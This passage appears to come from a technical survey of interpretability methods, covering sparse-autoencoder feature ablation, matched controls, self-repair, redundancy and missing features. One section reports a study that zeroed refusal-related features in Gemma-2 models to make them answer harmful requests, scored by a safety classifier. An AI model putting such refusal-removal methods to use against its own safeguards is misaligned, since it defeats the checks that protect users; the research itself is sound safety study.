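Each task had 50,000 prompts, all of which the intact model answered correctly. The researchers selected the features that were active at the last token on at least 90% of prompts, which gave between 4 and 78 features for each combination of task and SAE. They zeroed all the features in each set together at the last token and kept the error term. They did the same with 20 control sets of equal size, made up of other features with similar activation frequency and average strength.

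The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points, with the average fall for the control sets in brackets:

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka Batch TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 4.3 (1.7) | 34.9 (4.3) | 35.7 (4.2) |
| Labelling | 23.5 (6.6) | 81.6 (6.4) | 80.1 (5.3) |
| Rule completion | 28.7 (5.6) | 52.9 (4.3) | 82.1 (7.9) |
| Translation | 10.1 (1.3) | 27.1 (1.8) | 34.0 (2.5) |

The control is especially important here because accuracy started at 100%, so any disturbance could only lower it. For copying with the ReLU dictionary, we would expect removing similar features at random to cause more than a third of the 4.3-point drop. For labelling with the TopK dictionary, removing nine features lowered accuracy by 81.6 points, compared with 6.4 for the controls. This is strong evidence that the nine features matter as a group, but it doesn't show that each one is necessary.

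With tens of thousands of prompts, even a small drop is very unlikely to be chance, so statistical significance doesn't show that an effect is large. All twelve drops were significant at p < 10⁻³⁰⁰, including the one of 4.3 points. Cho and colleagues also found that deleting features had a significant effect in most layers, but many individual effects were small. For features that respond to content nouns, the largest category, deletion lowered the word's logit by an average of 0.063, and only 13% of these deletions changed it by more than 0.1. For numbers and digits, the average fall was 0.522.

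### The size of the edit

Zeroing feature 1 moves x by 4 units and changes the logit difference by 2.0, or 0.5 per unit. Zeroing feature 2 moves x by 1 unit and changes the logit difference by 0.2. Feature 1's effect is ten times as large in total but only 2.5 times as large per unit. The total measures how much a feature matters at its actual activation, and the effect per unit measures how sensitive the model is to the feature's direction.

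Dividing each effect by the length of the edit helps rule out that one method of choosing features does better only because it picks features with large activations. Guo and colleagues found that sets chosen by gradient had larger ablation effects on held-out prompts than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients, even after this division.

There is more than one way to make two edits equally strong, though. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same group of features from the same dictionary but calculated their activations with either the SAE's own encoder or a least-squares fit. Each set of activations gave an edit that carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural from one sentence into another. They rescaled the least-squares edit to match the encoder's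 edit and measured the remaining difference between their effects.

On 304 inputs to Llama 3.1 8B, matching the total length of the edits left an average gap of 0.181 logits, while matching the KL divergence they caused left a gap of 0.021. The encoder's edit made the model prefer the other sentence's verb in 175 cases. The length-matched edit did not do this in 11 of those cases and did it in one new case, while the KL-matched edit agreed with the encoder's edit in every case. But on 24 inputs about "himself" and "herself" in Gemma-2-2B, matching the length separately at each token position came closest, with a gap of 0.012 compared with 0.047 for KL.

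Matching by KL also makes the effects similar partly by construction, because the probabilities of the two answer words contribute to the KL. When Zhang and colleagues excluded those words from the KL, matching still brought the effects closer together than no rescaling did for subject–verb agreement, but it moved them further apart for gender. Anyone who claims that two edits were equally strong should therefore state which quantity was equal.

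### Damage to other abilities

An edit can also change a behaviour by breaking the model. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, tested the common claim that ablating sparse features changes a behaviour with less disturbance than steering along a single direction. They studied how Gemma-2-9B refuses harmful requests. They found a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmful prompts the model had answered from the average on those it had refused. They then ranked one layer's features by similarity to this direction and zeroed between 50 and 3,200 of them. For each of six data splits, they tested on 160 held-out prompts that the model normally refuses.

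They counted a success only if a safety classifier labelled the response unsafe and the text was coherent. The coherence test was necessary because only 31% of responses were coherent with 3,200 features zeroed. A human reader checked 30 responses that were labelled unsafe but failed the coherence test, and all 30 were degenerate text. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the coherence test was not enough. With 1,600 features zeroed, the success rate was 47.7% using the first classifier but 0.8% using another that tests whether a response carries out the request.

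The comparison with steering depended on how they matched the two methods. At equal success rates, the methods did not differ clearly. The table gives the results at equal edit sizes, as the success rate for feature ablation minus the rate for steering, in percentage points:

| Edit size relative to the activation | Steering at all layers | Steering at the same layer | Steering within the span of the ablated features |
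|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.15 | +9.4 | −3.4 | −0.6 |
| About 0.20 | +10.4 | −5.8 | −3.7 |
| About 0.30 | +6.6 | −28.6 | −20.4 |

In the first column of results, feature ablation does better than steering at all layers, but the ablation puts all of its change in one layer, while the steering spreads the same amount over the network. When Luo and colleagues steered at that layer alone, steering did better than ablation at every size of change. It also did at least as well as ablation when they restricted it to directions that the ablated features could produce. Feature ablation had an even larger advantage over all-layer steering in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-27B, but they did not repeat the same-layer comparison there, so that advantage may also come from concentrating the change in one layer.

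An edit with a low success rate can still damage unrelated abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, zeroing 1,600 random features had a success rate of only 1.5%, compared with 21.9% for the 1,600 top-ranked ones. But zeroing the random features lowered accuracy on a test of school mathematics from 70% to 38%, while zeroing the top-ranked ones lowered it only to 66%.

Luo and colleagues did not match these random features to the selected ones for activation strength. In Gemma-2-27B, zeroing 1,600 random features changed the activations by 2%, compared with 27.5% for the selected ones. Zeroing the random features had little effect on refusals, as we would expect from such a small edit, but we can't conclude that an unrelated edit that changed the activations by 27.5% would also have had little effect.

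### Averages that cancel

A feature's average effect can be close to zero even though the feature matters on every prompt, as when it helps on half of them and does equal harm on the other half. The average can also be small because the feature is usually off. For example, an effect of −2.0 on 5% of prompts and zero on the rest averages to −0.1.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tested directly whether features have consistent effects, by removing one feature at a time on many prompts and comparing the resulting changes in all the logits. Of the 239 features selected for the in-context tasks across the three dictionaries, only three changed the logits in roughly the same direction from prompt to prompt. Of the 10,632 features related to facts about cities and countries that had enough data, only 25 had a single consistent direction, and another 14 acted along one line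 but in opposite directions on different prompts.

This is consistent with the large drops in accuracy from ablating the in-context features as sets. A feature that helps with copying might raise the logit for "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another. Its average effect on the logit for "apple" would be close to zero, but its average effect on the logit for the correct word could still be large. The metric therefore has to measure the logit for the correct word on each prompt.

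Averaging absolute effects keeps positive and negative effects from cancelling out, but random variation pushes this average up because absolute values can't be negative. It needs the same matched controls as the ordinary average.

### The best of many results

Researchers often try many layers, factors or features and report the one with the largest effect, as Ameisen and colleagues did when they chose where to end each patch. This inflates the reported effect. For example, a feature with no real effect might have measured effects at 20 layers that vary by chance around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the layers are independent, the largest measured effect will be about 0.56 on average.

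The usual solution is to choose features on one set of prompts and measure their effect on another. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to select candidate features and a separate 1,755 for gradients and most interventions. They also stated which analyses they had planned and which they had added after seeing results. Another option is to run the same search on the control features and compare the best result from each search.

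An effect also needs an interval that shows how much it might change with different prompts. To compare two methods, Luo and colleagues tested both on the same prompts and calculated the interval from the difference on each prompt, so that variation in prompt difficulty did not widen it. Prompts made from one template are not independent, and treating them as if they were makes the interval too narrow, so Zhang and colleagues grouped sentences that share nouns and resampled whole groups.

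*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes that researchers first specify which inputs and interventions an average refers to. The method then gives intervals that remain valid even if researchers keep checking the results and stop whenever they like. For circuits in GPT-2 small, these intervals showed that the data did not support some apparent differences between methods.

These intervals usually cover only variation from the choice of prompts, not variation between dictionaries. In the induction experiment, dictionaries that differed only in their random seed gave effects that differed almost twofold.

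### Large effects from cancelling features

A large effect can also be an artefact of the dictionary, as with the features that partly cancel each other when they reconstruct the dominant direction in x. That direction comes from very large values, called massive activations, produced by early MLPs. These values help create attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention whatever the text is about.

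Delisle and Tan calculate how large a residue zeroing one of two cancelling features can leave. Suppose x has length a along the dominant direction, and the two features lie at an angle θ on either side of it. Each needs an activation of a / (2 cos θ). Zeroing one of them leaves a sideways component of length

(a / 2) tan θ

which grows without limit as θ approaches 90 degrees. For the pair in the earlier example, its length was 3. If the features instead point along (0.1, 0.995) and (0.1, −0.995), each with an activation of 40, they still add up to (8, 0), but zeroing the first leaves (4, −39.8). The sideways component is then about five times as long as the original vector. Zeroing both features leaves (0, 0), with no sideways component at all.

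Delisle and Tan measured cancellation in real dictionaries by adding up the squared lengths of the features' sideways contributions and dividing by the squared length of the sum of those contributions. Random sets of features gave values of 0.89–0.99, meaning almost no cancellation. Features that point partly along the dominant direction gave values from 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B to 457 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

They then ranked features by ablation effect again, this time leaving out every feature whose squared cosine with the dominant direction was at least 0.01. This excluded fewer than 4% of features. The table gives the average rise in the model's loss from zeroing each of the top 50 individually:

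| Model | All features | Without features near the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.097 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.054 | 0.006 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.110 | 0.018 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.018 | 0.015 |

Some fall is inevitable, because excluding features can only lower the average of the top 50. A test on subject–verb agreement is more informative. Delisle and Tan chose five features from each top 50 and tried to switch the model between "is" and "are" by patching in their activations from a sentence with a different subject. An attempt counted as a success only if patching from a sentence where another noun had changed left the answer the same. With the original ranking, the success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. With the new one, it was 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%. In Gemma-2-2B, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance,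 it was 64–65% with either ranking. In the three affected models, then, the features that did the most damage when removed were useless for changing this behaviour.

Switching to mean-ablation, gradients or integrated gradients doesn't solve the problem. In GPT-2, at most 13% of the top 50 features by any of these measures had a counterpart in a dictionary trained from another seed. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each positive activation with another positive value of the same feature, 83% of the top 50 had a counterpart. This probably works because the feature stays on and keeps partly cancelling the others. In Pythia-1.4B, the figure was only 27.5%. Two simpler checks are to measure the feature's cosine with the dominant direction, and to zero only the part of its contribution along that direction and see whether the effect disappears.

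### What a report of an effect should state

A full report of feature 1's effect might contain the following, with invented numbers:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Edit | Feature 1 set to zero at every token, error term kept |
| Prompts | 500 held-out prompts, with the feature active on 460 |
| Effect | Logit difference falls from 4.0 to 2.0; 95% interval for the fall, 1.8 to 2.2 |
| Separate logits | "are" falls by 1.7, "is" rises by 0.3 |
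| Consistency | Logit difference falls on 91% of prompts and rises on 1% |
| Whole site | Replacing the activation with its mean lowers the logit difference by 4.0 |
| Controls | 20 features matched for frequency and strength: average fall 0.1, largest 0.3 |
| Edit size | 4 units, or 20% of the length of x |
| Other abilities | Loss on ordinary text rises by 0.01 |
| Search | 12 layers tried on separate prompts, and the best one used here |
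| Other dictionaries | Closest features from two more seeds: falls of 1.7 and 2.3 |

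## When removing an important feature changes little

Zeroing a feature can leave the metric unchanged even when the model uses that feature. A second feature may have the same effect, or a later layer may change its output to compensate for the removal. Both can happen even with a perfect dictionary, though gaps in the dictionary can also produce a null result.

### When either feature is enough

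Suppose features a and b both represent the plural subject, each with an activation of 1, and the logit difference is

m = 4 min(1, a + b)

The two activations add up to 2, but m stops increasing once their sum reaches 1. Zeroing only a leaves m unchanged at 4 × min(1, 1) = 4, as does zeroing only b. Zeroing both lowers m to 0, so the pair is responsible for the whole logit difference even though the individual effects add up to 0.

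Reversing a (M = −1) does have an effect, because a + b is then 0 and so is m. Zeroing a removes only the surplus, while a negative activation also cancels b. This produces the "late drop" curve from the earlier table, which suggests redundancy but doesn't prove it.

At a = b = 1 the slope is zero, so attribution patching gives each feature a score of zero and the threshold removes both from the circuit. Integrated gradients also gives zero if it lowers a alone, because the slope stays at zero along the whole path. If the two features are at the same site and integrated gradients lowers them together, the slope is 4 for half of the path, and each feature gets an estimate of about −2.

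Redundancy can also be partial. If m = 4 min(1, 0.7(a + b)), zeroing either feature lowers m from 4 to 2.8. The two individual effects add up to 2.4, but zeroing both features lowers m by 4.

### When the model needs both

Now suppose that

m = 4 max(0, a + b − 1)

With both activations at 1, m is again 4. Zeroing either feature lowers it to 0, so each has an effect of −4. The two effects add up to −8, although m was only 4 to begin with. Both measurements are correct, because the logit difference depends on both features being active. But the effects are not shares of the logit difference, and they don't show that either feature produces all of it by itself.

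*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a general property of the indirect effect, which includes interaction terms that measure how much a component's effect depends on the state of other components. The researchers found that, in a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, components whose importance depends on others appeared to have either no effect or a larger effect than they really did.

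We can measure the interaction by subtracting the sum of the single effects from the joint effect. The result is −4 when either feature is enough, +4 when both are necessary, and 0 when the features contribute independently. Independent features can look redundant if we measure effects in probabilities instead of logits. For example, if two independent features each contribute 2.0 to a logit difference of 4.0, zeroing one lowers the probability of "are" by 10 percentage points, while zeroing both lowers it by 48.

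### Removing a feature or restoring it

The opposite experiment starts from a run in which the behaviour is broken and restores one node. For example, a researcher could run the model on "The teacher" and give one feature the activation it has on "The teachers". In the invented cases, the broken run has a = b = 0:

| | Either is enough | Model needs both | Effects add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 min(1, a + b) | 4 max(0, a + b − 1) | 2a + 2b |
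| Remove a from the working run | 4 → 4 | 4 → 0 | 4 → 2 |
| Remove both | 4 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 4 → 0 |
| Restore a in the broken run | 0 → 4 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 2 |

Removing features identifies those that the model needs together but misses those that can replace each other. Restoring them does the reverse. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* for what they call AND, OR and ADDER gates. Most circuit-finding methods only use removal, so they tend to leave out part or all of an OR gate. If a method tests edges one at a time and deletes those whose removal changes little, it will delete the first of two redundant edges and keep the second, so the resulting circuit depends on the order of the tests.

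Chen and colleagues built circuits in GPT-2 small both by removing edges and by restoring them, using the earlier prompts about Mary and John. They labelled an edge AND if only removal found it, OR if only restoring found it, and ADDER if both did. They then removed one or two edges leading into the same node. For OR edges, removing one had little effect. For AND edges, removing one had about the same effect as removing two. For ADDER edges, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. The labels came from similar interventions, so these results were partly guaranteed.

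Earlier research on the functions of attention heads provides a more independent check. OR edges almost always came from heads that this research had assigned the same function, while AND edges usually came from heads with different functions. However, the labels depend on the two circuits being similar in size. If the removal circuit is much larger, some ADDER edges appear only in it and are mislabeled AND.

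### Self-repair

In the first invented case, b keeps the same activation when a is removed. Later parts of a model can also change their output after an ablation and make up for some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

The usual evidence that later layers compensate for a removed component comes from comparing the component's direct effect on a token's logit with how much the logit falls when the component is removed. The direct effect is what the component's output adds to the logit through the unembedding, ignoring what later layers do with it. If later layers also use the output to support the same token, removing the component should lower the logit by more than the direct effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that the logit usually fell by less. They studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on factual prompts, such as one asking which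 sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on 15 other prompts.

In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention in layer 18. The attention in layer 20 then contributed more to the model's top answer, an increase they named after the Hydra, the monster that grows new heads. Several late MLPs also lowered that answer's logit less than before. The model made up for only part of the loss. It had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, so training had not prepared it for missing parts.

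*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studies a less drastic edit than removing a whole layer. It ablates single attention heads in several models, on general text instead of one kind of prompt. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

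Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but on average it was incomplete. The amount of repair also varied greatly between tokens for the same head, from almost no recovery of the logit to a logit higher than before the ablation.

Part of the repair comes from normalisation and involves no response from any later head or neuron. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the final normalisation step scales up everything that remains. If S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation, the change in the logit is

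Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect of 0.5 disappears, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% rescaling hides more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they treat this as a rough indication, since the ratio is unstable and they had to cap it between 0 and 100%.

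Zero-ablation can make the rescaling worse. In Pythia-160M, resampling one head's output gave an S/S′ above 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Setting the output to zero raised that share to 100%.

The late MLPs account for another part of the self-repair. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit, and a later neuron reads its output and subtracts 0.7x, leaving a net contribution of 0.3x. Ablating the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. By the definition above, this counts as 0.7x of self-repair.

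Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons did much of this self-repair. In Llama-7B, the most important of the layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. Different prompts involved different neurons. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the later components respond to the signal all the time, and that ablating it only reveals this response.

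They gave four models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, statements to judge as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for just over half of the difference between the verdicts. They could then express any value v given to a core neuron as a dose:

λ = 2(mid − v) / (a′ − a)

Here a is the neuron's activation on the prompt, a′ is its activation on the partner prompt, and mid is the average of the two. A dose of 1 leaves the activation at a, a dose of 0 sets it to mid, and a dose of −1 sets it to a′.

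Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 2 × 5 / (4 − 6) = −5. This pushes the neuron past its value for "false" by twice the normal difference between the two values, instead of removing the signal for "true". Ahmad and colleagues note that neurons specialised for a task rarely have a midpoint of zero, so zero-ablation is rarely neutral.

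Mean-ablation is neutral on average if the reference set is balanced, but not necessarily on a given pair. If the mean is 5 and a pair has activations of 5.6 and 5.4, replacing 5.6 with the mean is also a dose of −5, because the two activations are so close together. In their data, mean-ablation reached doses as large as 5.1 in absolute value. They also calculated the doses for two important heads in GPT-2 small on the prompts about names. The median dose was almost exactly 0 for both heads, but the dose was outside −1 to 1 on 8% of pairs for one head and 40% for the other.

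Zeroing is a less extreme dose for many sparse features. If a feature has an activation of 4 on the plural prompt and is inactive on the singular one, zeroing it on the plural prompt gives λ = −1, the same edit as patching in its value from the singular prompt. Multiplying such a feature's activation by M gives a dose of λ = 2M − 1, so reversing its sign (M = −1) gives −3, and M = −5 gives −11.

Within the range from −1 to 1, Ahmad and colleagues describe a later component's contribution to the verdict as a straight line:

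E = own + γλ

A component with negative γ is called a counterweight. It pushes against the verdict more strongly when the core's signal is stronger. In Gemma-2-9B, one late neuron contributed −2.1 to the correct verdicts in the intact model, summed over a true and a false statement, and +1.1 when the core neurons were swapped to their partner values. After an ablation, such a neuron looks like a backup compensating for what was removed.

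A single deletion can't distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on only when needed, but intervening at several strengths can. A backup's response should stay flat and then rise, whereas a counterweight's should change steadily. Ahmad and colleagues selected 81 later directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth, and 68 of them had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 moved in the same direction as the core. Lines fitted to the responses at three strengths predicted those at two intermediate strengths fairly well, explaining 65–91% of the variance depending on the model. A gentle curve fitted even better, so the results support a gradual response more strongly than an exactly linear one.

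### What remains of self-repair

Removing a component does often lower a logit by less than the component's direct effect, but if counterweights are the reason, the ablation still measures the component's net contribution correctly. In the example with 0.7x, the early component's net contribution to the intact model was 0.3x. The direct effect overstated this contribution because it left out the neuron that cancels most of it.

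The prompts about Mary and John provide the best evidence for backups. Three attention heads in GPT-2 small, called name movers, copy the right name to the output, and earlier research identified eight other heads as their backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers, and the logit difference between the names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups had preserved part of the behaviour.

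These results are compatible with a response that was always present. The backups already contributed something in the intact model, and their contribution grew steadily as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues tested seven heads they label as backups and found that five behaved as counterweights, with slopes no steeper than −0.13, while the other two barely responded. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a different head, which suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict. Ahmad and colleagues altered two name movers, whereas Gong and colleagues removed three, so the sizes of their effects aren't directly comparable.

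Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads, including the backups, may be able to do the same job, and that the first one to do it also removes the signal that the job still needs doing. In support of this, the backups started copying names when they received the input that the name movers normally read. The idea doesn't fit every head, however, since they noticed no self-repair for heads that attend to the previous token or complete repeated sequences.

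Ahmad and colleagues do not rule out components that are truly dormant until an ablation activates them, because their main experiments cover one task and a set of directions chosen for their readable weights. In their strongest examples, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's much larger estimate, because swapping a neuron's value doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way deleting a head does.

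The counterweight account therefore explains many cases that looked like active repair, though rescaling and real backups may explain others. The experiments tested layers, heads and directions taken from the weights, not the features of a learned dictionary, so we can't use them to estimate how often removing a sparse feature shows no effect for these reasons.

### Tests that expose redundancy

Three invented cases show how to tell these mechanisms apart. In all of them, the logit difference starts at 4 and zeroing a changes nothing:

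- Either is enough: m = 4 min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1.
- Dormant backup: m = 4(a + b), with a = 1 and b computed later as max(0, 1 − a).
- Counterweight: m = 4 + 4a − 4b, with a = 1 and b computed later as a copy of a.

| Intervention | Either is enough | Dormant backup | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero a | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Zero b | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Zero both | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Zero a, hold b at its original value | 4 | 0 | 0 |

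No single row separates all three cases, but the last row and either of the two rows above it together do. Reversing a is less reliable. It lowers m to 0 when either feature is enough, but when the second feature is a dormant backup, that backup rises to 2 and keeps m at 4.

When a particular feature seems likely to be compensating for the removed one, for example because it has a similar label or similar activations, the simplest test is to ablate both together. Removing the name mover heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. Testing every pair takes many runs, because a circuit of 500 features has 124,750 pairs. Ablating larger groups also requires the matched controls described earlier.

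A cheaper search removes the main set of components first and then tests each remaining candidate. Gong and colleagues score a candidate by how much its ablation effect grows once the main set is gone:

score = size of effect with the main set removed − size of effect in the intact model

For b in the table above, the score is 4 both when either feature is enough on its own and when b is a dormant backup. It is −4 when b is a counterweight, whose effect disappears when a is removed. Scoring 500 candidates takes about 1,000 runs, instead of one for each pair. Without subtracting the effect in the intact model, the search would also find components that were important all along.

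On the prompts about names, the score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The figure was 67% for the best score based only on the intact model, and 76% for the effect after removal without the subtraction. Gong and colleagues also tested the score after removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage and lay at similar depths. Its figure fell to about 40%, worse than chance, so the method was not just finding heads that matter whenever the model is damaged.

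The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. The score agreed with a separate measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests on four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires a main set to remove first, so a researcher who has found neither of two redundant features cannot use it.

To test for repair (the last row of the table), the researcher ablates the feature, holds a later component at its output in the intact model, and checks whether the ablation's effect gets larger. When Gong and colleagues held the eight heads their score ranked highest, the logit difference fell by 0.90 more than when they only removed the name movers. With eight random heads, it fell by 0.27 more, though this varied a lot between sets of prompts. Fixing the normalisation factors in the same way shows how much of the repair is only rescaling. When they did this, the backups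 kept about 80% of the growth in their effects, so rescaling was not the main cause.

Constrained patching already does some of this blocking, because it fixes the attention patterns, as well as the MLP outputs up to the last layer of the patch. If the effect grows as the patch covers more layers, the MLPs in those layers may have been compensating, or the patch may now include more of the feature's contributions. Holding the MLPs fixed without adding the feature's later contributions would distinguish these explanations.

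## How features go missing from the analysis

Suppose the dictionary in the running example had never learned feature 1. The model and the prompt are the same, so x is the same and the logit difference is still 4.0. But the error term is whatever the listed features leave over, so feature 1's contribution moves there:

| Node | Contribution with feature 1 in the dictionary | Contribution without it |
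|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2.0 | not listed |
| Feature 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Error term | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Total | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Zeroing every listed feature now lowers the logit difference only from 4.0 to 3.8, even though the model depends on the plural subject as much as before. The effect is small because the researcher never removed the feature that matters, not because redundancy or self-repair compensated for the removal.

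A real case would be less tidy than the table, because a dictionary trained without feature 1 might use its other features to reconstruct part of the missing direction. If a feature for nouns accounted for 0.5 of the 2.0, zeroing that feature would have a small effect, and the plural would look like a minor part of what the noun feature does.

Here the error term includes the missing contribution, so we can at least see how large it is. Several other kinds of missing feature add nothing to the error term.

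### Too few features

A dictionary holds a limited number of features, and training fills it with those that reduce the reconstruction error most. If no other feature covers a direction, adding a feature for it reduces the average squared error by the share of tokens on which the feature is active times its squared activation. A feature active on 1% of tokens with an activation of 2 reduces the error by 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. One active on 0.1% of tokens with an activation of 4 reduces it by 0.001 × 16 = 0.016. If there is room for only one, training favours the first, even if the first never affects the output and the second determines the answer on the prompt we are studying.

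Ameisen and colleagues give the limited size of their dictionary as one reason for their error nodes. In one example they report, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request to write malware. The letters of the request were scrambled, with capitals scattered through it. Features related to refusal were active where the answer began, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph could not show what had activated those features. The prompt is a hard case for any dictionary because it is unlike normal text.

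A dictionary can also have less capacity than its size suggests. Shi and colleagues note that some features never activate after training, and these "dead" features contribute nothing to the reconstruction. A feature in the dictionary can still be missing from the graph if the graph is limited to the most influential features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, includes only the top 7,500.

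### Features with holes and features in pieces

In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general feature should cover. Suppose that, after "The teachers", x contains 4 units along a direction for plurals and 3 units along a perpendicular direction for the word "teacher". Two separate features would need activations of 4 and 3, a total of 7. A single "teachers" feature along (0.8, 0.6) can produce the same vector with an activation of 5. Training penalises total activation, so it favours the single feature. The general plural feature stays off after "The teachers", although it may be on after other plurals.

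Zeroing the plural feature on this prompt has no effect, and the error term is no larger than before. The dictionary still contains the information about the plural, but in a feature labeled "teachers". Ameisen and colleagues describe the general feature as having holes, as when a feature for US cities excludes New York and Los Angeles.

A feature for words that begin with E may be off on "elephants" because a feature for elephants already covers the letter. One experiment tested what a circuit would miss when a small Gemma model identifies first letters. Each prompt contained examples such as "Tartan has the first letter: T" and then a word beginning with E. The metric was the logit for "E" minus the average logit for the other 25 letters. Averaged over 5,000 prompts, two features in a layer 5 dictionary had gradient scores about ten times as large as any other feature's. A sparse circuit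 would probably keep only those two. But on about 20% of prompts, including one with the token "Env", some other feature had the highest score.

This doesn't look like ordinary absorption. The "teachers" feature above has a cosine of 0.8 with the plural direction because it has to reproduce part of that direction. In the experiment, the feature that took over had a cosine above 0.025 with either main feature in only 6% of cases, compared with nearly a quarter of all features in the dictionary, which is about what we would expect from random directions. The experiment's author suggests that some of the missing features may be backups for the main two but did not test this. The scores were also estimated from gradients rather than measured by ablation. Still, the experiment shows that a circuit chosen from average scores can leave out the most important feature on one prompt in five.

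A related problem is feature splitting, where one concept is spread over many specific features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature they found was active on only some. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew.

Splitting makes a concept look unimportant when we average over prompts. If ten features each replaced feature 1 on a different tenth of the prompts, zeroing any one would lower the logit difference by 2.0 where it was active, but by only 0.2 on average. That is no more than the effect of zeroing feature 2, and a threshold could remove all ten. Ameisen and colleagues deal with this by grouping features by hand, as they did on the acronym prompt. A smaller dictionary would have more general features but leave more of the model's computation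 in the error nodes.

### Exact reconstruction with different features

A dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly without finding the features the model uses. Delisle and Tan prove this for activations that all lie along a single direction. Infinitely many TopK dictionaries reconstruct such activations exactly, and the active features in one can be almost perpendicular to those in another.

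Their proof uses cancelling features like those described earlier. Let v be (1, 0, 0). One dictionary can reconstruct v with zero error by combining features along (0.1, 0.995, 0) and (0.1, −0.995, 0), and another can do the same with features along (0.1, 0, 0.995) and (0.1, 0, −0.995). Neither dictionary contains v, and the cosine between a feature from one pair and a feature from the other is 0.01. The proof covers an extreme case, since real activations vary along many directions.

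A test on a model trained on astronomical data suggests the problem also matters in practice. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tried to change the model's behaviour with directions from 15 sparse dictionaries. All of them worked better than random directions of the same length, but some worked much better than others, and reconstruction error did not predict which. The main dictionary left only 3.2% of the variance unexplained. Subtracting one group's average activation from another's gave a better direction than the dictionaries did on average. The test covered only one target in one model, so the dictionaries might do better on other targets.

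### The wrong site

A dictionary can only capture what the model represents at the site where it is applied. In the agreement circuit that Marks and colleagues found for sentences like "The girl that the assistants hate", attention moves the main subject's number to the last word around layer 16. If the main subject were plural, a dictionary applied at layer 10 would probably have no active feature for that plural at the last word, even though the model already represents it a few words earlier.

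Small differences in where researchers look within a model matter too. Arora and colleagues looked for agreement neurons inside the MLP. If they had looked only at its output, they would have concluded that the behaviour depends on a huge number of units.

A feature can also be spread over several layers. Suppose three MLPs in a row each write 1 unit along the same direction, giving the feature a total strength of 3. Learning this feature reduces the squared error by only 1 on each token for a dictionary trained on one MLP's output, but by 9 for a dictionary trained on the sum of all three. The single-layer dictionary is therefore more likely to leave the feature out, though Shi and colleagues point out that structure spread across layers does not by itself force an error at any one layer.

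### Causes that act through attention

As with "National" in the acronym prompt, an attribution graph has no edge for a feature's effect on where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a prompt that mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and ends on a second "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the first "Sally" to the answer, which explain that the model produced "Sally" because the word appeared earlier, but not why it attended to that word instead of another.

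The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options but left out how the model picked the option containing 1945.

Kamath and colleagues fill this gap by splitting up the attention score, the number that determines how much a head attends from one token to another. Before the scores compete with each other, each is a product of the activations at the two positions:

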